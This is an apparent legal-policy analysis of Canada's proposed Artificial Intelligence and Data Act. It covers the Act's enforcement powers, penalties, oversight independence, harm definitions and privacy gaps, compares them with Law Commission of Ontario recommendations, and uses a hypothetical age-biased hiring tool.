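The Law Commission of Ontario also argued that assessing a system's risk is different from determining whether it violates human rights. A risk assessment usually weighs likely harm against benefits such as efficiency. The commission wrote that, with rare exceptions, human rights take priority over such interests and are not to be balanced against them. It added that some systems will inevitably fall outside any "high risk" category.

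Suppose the housing benefit tool handles 10,000 applications and wrongly refuses 20 of them, an error rate of 0.2 percent. An assessor might reasonably call that low risk. But if all 20 applicants have a disability that interrupts their work history, and the software treats gaps in employment as a warning sign, each of them may have a discrimination claim. The small number of errors would not be a defence to any of those claims. A system can also belong in a high-risk category without ever violating anyone's rights.

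This is a weakness in a law like AIDA, where the duty to look for biased output depended on classification. A company whose system fell outside the classes would not have had to check it for discrimination, unless the system was general-purpose. Discrimination by such a system would still have been unlawful under human rights statutes. The commission slightly overstates the priority of rights, because human rights law accepts some justifications for treating people differently. AIDA's definition of biased output likewise covered only differences made "without justification".

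### Prohibited uses

McPhail and colleagues observe that AIDA did not prohibit any technology as too dangerous for a democracy, and ask whether it should have. The Law Commission of Ontario appears to disagree on the first point in its October 2025 submission, where it writes that AIDA, the Federal Directive and Ontario's new act all include "red-lines" and "pre-emptive risk identification".

The bill's text supports McPhail and colleagues. The LCO's sentence combines banning a use with labelling it high-risk in advance, but all of its evidence from AIDA concerns labelling. The LCO quotes the definition of a high-impact system and reproduces the seven classes, though without the exception for medical devices. It also acknowledges that the original bill did not identify any high-risk systems in advance. The bill as tabled neither banned particular uses nor labelled them in advance, and the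 amendments would have added only the labels.

The closest AIDA came to a ban was its general offence for serious harm. Blakes' *Federal Government Proposes New Law*, a law firm's summary, says that AIDA would make it an offence to make available or use a system "likely to cause serious harms". The offence also required actual harm, as well as knowledge or recklessness, so a company could have sold the most intrusive surveillance software without committing it, as long as nobody suffered serious harm. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop operating a high-impact system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm, but that power applied only to individual systems, not whole kinds of technology.

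The EU act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The amended AIDA would instead have placed software that infers employees' moods from their faces in the biometrics class, so a company could have sold it after completing the required assessments and tests. Bill 194 went further than AIDA on this point by giving Ontario an express power to prohibit uses of AI by regulation, but the LCO criticized the bill for setting no criteria for using that power.

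The LCO has not proposed a final list of bans either. In June 2024 it named uses that Ontario should strongly consider prohibiting, including facial recognition for surveillance, predictive policing, emotion recognition and social scoring. It said it was not ready to recommend definitive prohibitions, because American experience with police facial recognition had shown that these rules are complex and depend heavily on public consultation. It preferred that any list be in the statute itself, to encourage public debate. AIDA's schedule would have met that preference only in part, since cabinet could have rewritten it.

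In the fourth recommendation of its October 2025 submission, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) applies the same approach to federal law. It asks Ottawa to hold public consultations on which uses of AI the law should prohibit, designate as high-risk in advance or otherwise hold to higher standards. The LCO wants industry, police, community groups and the people these systems affect to take part. It also told the government that it would start its own project on red lines and advance risk identification in early 2026, separate from its work on AI in criminal justice.

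## Enforcement, remedies and the protection of rights

AIDA would have let the industry minister investigate a company, order it to fix problems and, in urgent cases, make it stop using an AI system. It would have given people harmed by the system no complaint procedure, no right to an investigation and no claim to compensation.

### The minister's powers

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) would have tied most of the minister's powers to some ground for suspicion. Without any such ground, the minister could have ordered a company to publish information related to its duties, except confidential business information. The minister could also have demanded the company's general records, which described its safeguards and its reasons for deciding whether a system was high-impact. To see more detailed records,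 the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output. An audit would have required reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken one of its duties or ignored a demand for records.

The company would have done the audit itself or hired an independent auditor, depending on the order, and would have paid for it either way. The bill gave the minister's own staff no power to enter a company's premises or test its software. After the audit, the minister could have ordered the company to take specific steps to deal with anything in the report.

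The minister would not have needed an audit to order a company to stop using a high-impact system, but would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was "a serious risk of imminent harm". The bill defined harm and biased output separately, so bias alone would not have met this test, triggered a company's duty to notify the minister of material harm, or allowed the minister to warn the public about a dangerous system. A biased system can also cause financial loss or psychological injury. The minister could have acted on those harms, but would have had to show them as well as the bias.

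The bill did not make disobeying one of these orders a separate offence, though doing so might have counted as obstruction. The minister could instead have filed the order in the Federal Court, making it enforceable as an order of that court.

### Fines, penalties and prison

The bill had two groups of offences. One covered breaches of the regulatory duties in sections 6 to 12 and obstructing or misleading investigators. The other covered general offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that is likely to cause serious harm and then does. The maximum punishments depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the more serious procedure, or by summary conviction.

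| | Regulatory offences | General offences |
|---|---|---|
| Company, on indictment | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | $25 million or 5% of global revenue |
| Company, summary conviction | $5 million or 2% | $20 million or 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | Fine set by the court | Fine set by the court, up to five years less a day in prison, or both |
| Individual, summary conviction | $50,000 | $100,000, up to two years less a day in prison, or both |

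For companies, the higher of the two figures applied, so a company with $2 billion in annual revenue could have faced a fine of up to $60 million for failing to set up measures against bias. It could have defended itself by showing that it had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. First Reference, a publisher of compliance guidance, drew attention to the possible prison term for individuals. The maximum term is one day shorter than the one at which the Charter guarantees a jury trial.

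The bill also provided for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal prosecution. These would probably have been the usual response to ordinary breaches. The Department of Justice's *Charter Statement* on Bill C-27 (2022) notes that the privacy statute in the same bill capped such penalties, whereas cabinet would have set the amounts under AIDA by regulation. Cabinet would also have decided how companies could appeal, and could have let the minister choose the people who ran the scheme.

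### A commissioner inside the ministry

Under section 33, the minister could have designated a senior official of the department as the AI and Data Commissioner, "whose role is to assist the Minister". The commissioner would have had only the powers the minister delegated, and the minister could have left the post empty. Tech Newsday reported that some critics contrasted this official with the federal Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament.

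McPhail and colleagues object that the department responsible for enforcing AIDA was also responsible for economic development and encouraging AI innovation. A minister who had just announced a company's new research centre might hesitate to shut down its main product a few months later. AIDA never took effect, so there is no enforcement record to show whether this would have happened. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry nevertheless listed the concern among his reasons for amending the bill.

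Barry Sookman, who supported waiting for Canada's trading partners to act, testified that the bill gave a minister too much power. His complaint overlaps with the one about independence, but the two needed different remedies. Moving the powers to an independent commissioner would have removed the conflict of interest, and writing tighter limits into the statute would have narrowed the powers, but neither change would have done both.

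The minister's amendments mostly concerned who would investigate. The commissioner would have taken over the power to demand documents and order audits, and could have carried out audits directly. To do so, the commissioner could have entered business premises, copied data and tested AI systems. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The commissioner would also have published an annual report on enforcement.

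The amendments would have made investigations more independent but left the main decisions with the minister, who would have kept the power to order a company to fix a breach, publish information or stop operating a system. They would also have widened the power to stop a system, allowing its use when a company could not be brought into compliance, whether or not harm was imminent. A commissioner who found serious bias in a product would still have needed the minister to act on it. The commissioner would have remained a departmental official, with no fixed term and no statutory protection from removal. If the minister designated nobody, the commissioner's powers would have gone to the minister.

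The documents of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) describe the commissioner in different ways. In June 2024 the LCO wrote that the commissioner was "largely responsible for enforcing the Act" and that many people had voiced concerns about a lack of independence. It did not say whether it shared those concerns. It supported independent oversight in principle for Ontario's public sector, but was "less certain about the institutional design or placement of these functions", partly because the province already had a privacy commissioner and a human rights commission. McPhail and colleagues state more bluntly, in a heading, that AIDA "does not include independent oversight".

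In October 2025 the Law Commission of Ontario cited the commissioner as an example in a passage headed "Independent Oversight", but left out the concerns it had reported the year before. A reader could easily conclude that AIDA had an independent regulator. But the passage also covers enforcement procedures in general, of which the commissioner is a fair example. McPhail and colleagues are right about independence in both versions of the bill. The phrase "largely responsible" fits only the amended version, because the bill as tabled made the minister responsible for enforcement.

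### Which harms counted

The duty to reduce risks covered only biased output and physical, psychological, financial or property harm to individuals. McPhail and colleagues call this view "exclusively individualistic". They list harms to groups or society that it seems to leave out, including the collective loss of privacy, the reproduction of existing biases, and violations of Indigenous data sovereignty (Indigenous peoples' authority over data about their communities). Amnesty International told the industry committee that these broader harms were "now widely recognized but ignored under this Act". The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also raised systemic harm in a brief on the bill.

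AIDA as tabled would not have required a social media company to do anything if its ranking system spread false stories about how to vote but treated people of every race, sex and age alike. The stories would damage the election, but most readers would suffer no injury and lose no money.

The criticism is weaker for discrimination. The Act's definition of "biased output" included indirect discrimination and discrimination on a combination of grounds, so it could have covered a system that reproduced old patterns of exclusion. A company usually cannot detect that kind of bias from one person's result and has to compare results across groups. A duty framed around individuals would therefore have required some attention to groups in practice.

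Austin and colleagues' consolidated text shows that the minister's amendments left the definition of harm unchanged but addressed effects on society elsewhere. Cabinet would have had to consider these effects before changing the list of high-impact uses. Makers of general-purpose systems would have had to make best efforts to ensure that people could identify AI-generated text, images, audio and video, a duty the minister connected with disinformation.

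The amendments would also have required companies to assess the "adverse impacts" of high-impact and general-purpose systems before first making them available. The bill did not define that phrase, which is broad enough to include damage to an election. But companies would then have had to mitigate only "risks of harm or biased output". The social media company might have had to record the danger to the election in its assessment without having to mitigate it.

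### Privacy and the separate privacy tribunal

McPhail and colleagues also criticize AIDA for not stating without qualification that privacy is a fundamental right, even though it regulated technologies that depend on data. They cite the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, which said that privacy usually supports commercial innovation but should prevail in the rare cases where the two unavoidably conflict.

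Such a statement could have influenced how officials and courts interpreted the act. It would probably have changed companies' duties very little, because loss of privacy did not in itself count as harm. If a shopping centre used AI to track visitors' faces from store to store, and nobody suffered distress or lost money, there would have been no harm to mitigate. Adding loss of privacy to the definition of harm would have changed those duties more. The amendments would also have removed the bill's rule on anonymized data, the regulatory duty most closely connected with privacy. They would have added duties concerning the data used to develop AI, but left the content of those duties to be set by regulation.

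Some of the criticisms that McPhail and colleagues group with AIDA are about the other two statutes in Bill C-27. The proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act would not have allowed administrative penalties against companies that broke the rules on "legitimate interest", the exception that let them use personal information without consent, or the rules on sharing de-identified information with public bodies for socially beneficial purposes. McPhail and colleagues worry that this would have left the Privacy Commissioner without an effective response when companies misused personal information to train AI.

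Many organizations also objected that the privacy tribunal in Part 2 of the bill would lack independence because the minister would choose its members. The complaint about the AI and Data Commissioner was similar, but the tribunal had no role in AIDA, so making it more independent would not have changed how the government enforced the AI rules. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36 (Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act) introduced*, a separate privacy bill introduced in 2026 would regulate automated decision-making and create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, but does not bring back AIDA.

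### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job with a furniture retailer in Ontario. The retailer uses screening software it bought from a company in another province. The software learned from the retailer's past hires, most of whom were under 35, and it gives low scores to people who finished school before 1995. The retailer rejects her without an interview.

Hiring was on the minister's list of high-impact uses, so under the amended bill the vendor would have had to assess and mitigate the risk of age bias and test whether its measures worked. If the retailer managed the software in the course of interprovincial trade, it would have had similar duties and would also have had to publish a description of how it used the software. Neither company would have had to tell the applicant that software had scored her or explain the score, because the amended bill's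 notice rule covered only systems that people might mistake for a human.

AIDA required companies to take measures against biased output but did not make every biased output an offence, so her rejection alone would not have proved a breach. A vendor that had tested its product carefully and missed the problem could have argued that it had complied or had exercised due diligence.

She could have written to the commissioner, but the bill did not require anyone to investigate or reply. If the commissioner had audited the vendor and found a breach, the minister could have ordered the vendor to correct the software, or to withdraw it if it could not be corrected. Any fine or penalty would have gone to the government. AIDA would have given her no right to sue for damages, while the privacy statute in the same bill would have allowed some people to sue after a finding that a company had broken that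 statute's rules.

Human rights law already gives her more than this. The Law Commission of Ontario notes that private organizations must comply with human rights legislation when they develop or use AI. Under Ontario's Human Rights Code, she generally has a year to apply to the province's human rights tribunal. She has to prove only that her age was a factor in the rejection, not that the retailer meant to discriminate, and the retailer can then try to justify its decision. The tribunal can award compensation for lost income and injury to her dignity, and order the retailer to change how it hires. If the employer were a bank or an airline, she would go to the Canadian Human Rights Commission instead. The federal act caps compensation for pain and suffering at $20,000, with up to $20,000 more if the discrimination was wilful or reckless.

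An applicant rejected by a retailer sees only her own rejection. She does not know how the software scored other applicants, or whether the retailer used software at all. In its June 2024 submission, the Law Commission of Ontario quotes the New Zealand Law Foundation's warning that individuals will lack the knowledge or means to hold algorithms to account, and are also likely to lack a "wide-angle" view of the algorithms' effects.

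AIDA could have helped with this indirectly. The published descriptions might have told her that the retailer used screening software, and an audit might have revealed the pattern in the software's scores. The bill as tabled would have let the minister share information with federal and provincial human rights bodies if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken, or was likely to break, a law that they enforced. The amendments would have let the commissioner share any information relevant to their work. But she would not have received the information herself. Ontario's human rights commission does not handle individual complaints, so she might have benefited only if it had brought its own case or intervened in hers.

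AIDA's lack of a remedy was less serious for discrimination than it first appears, because another law provided one. The applicant's problem was a lack of evidence. Some of that evidence would have been collected under AIDA, but she would have had no right under the Act to see it.

### What the LCO asked for in October 2025

In its first recommendation, the Law Commission of Ontario asked the federal government for a statute on public sector AI that included "dedicated AI remedial provisions". These would let people challenge both an individual decision and the AI system behind it. The commission also wanted independent oversight of particular systems and of AI in general, though it did not say what kind of body should provide it.

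The LCO called for regular audits to check that systems work as intended, do not discriminate and do not "drift" (change in performance over time). It also called for periodic independent reviews of high-risk systems, involving data scientists, lawyers and members of the communities most affected. The LCO writes that AIDA, like the Federal Directive, linked the frequency and type of audit to risk. The bill's text offers little support for this, because the power to order an audit depended on a suspected breach. A risky system might never have been audited if its owner appeared to follow the rules.

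The LCO also recommended a duty to "measure, correct and audit bias". This is somewhat stronger than AIDA's duty to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of biased output, because a company can mitigate a risk without correcting every bias it finds.

The third recommendation was that the federal government develop strategies for "human rights by design" and "fairness by design", so that organizations would address human rights and fairness while building a system instead of waiting for complaints. The human rights strategy could include data standards, bias testing and impact assessments, and private companies could adopt it too. The fairness strategy concerns procedural fairness, such as notice, a chance to respond and reasons for a decision. Those obligations bind only public bodies, so the furniture retailer would still not owe the applicant an explanation.

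The LCO wants many of the same rules to apply to private companies, and lists five: compliance with human rights and privacy law, risk-based regulation, impact assessments, the duty concerning bias, and audits. Remedies and independent oversight are not on the list, though this may not be deliberate, because the LCO presents the five as examples. If Parliament enacted only those five, the retailer would have to test its software for age bias and correct what it found, but the applicant would still have to take her own case to the human rights tribunal.
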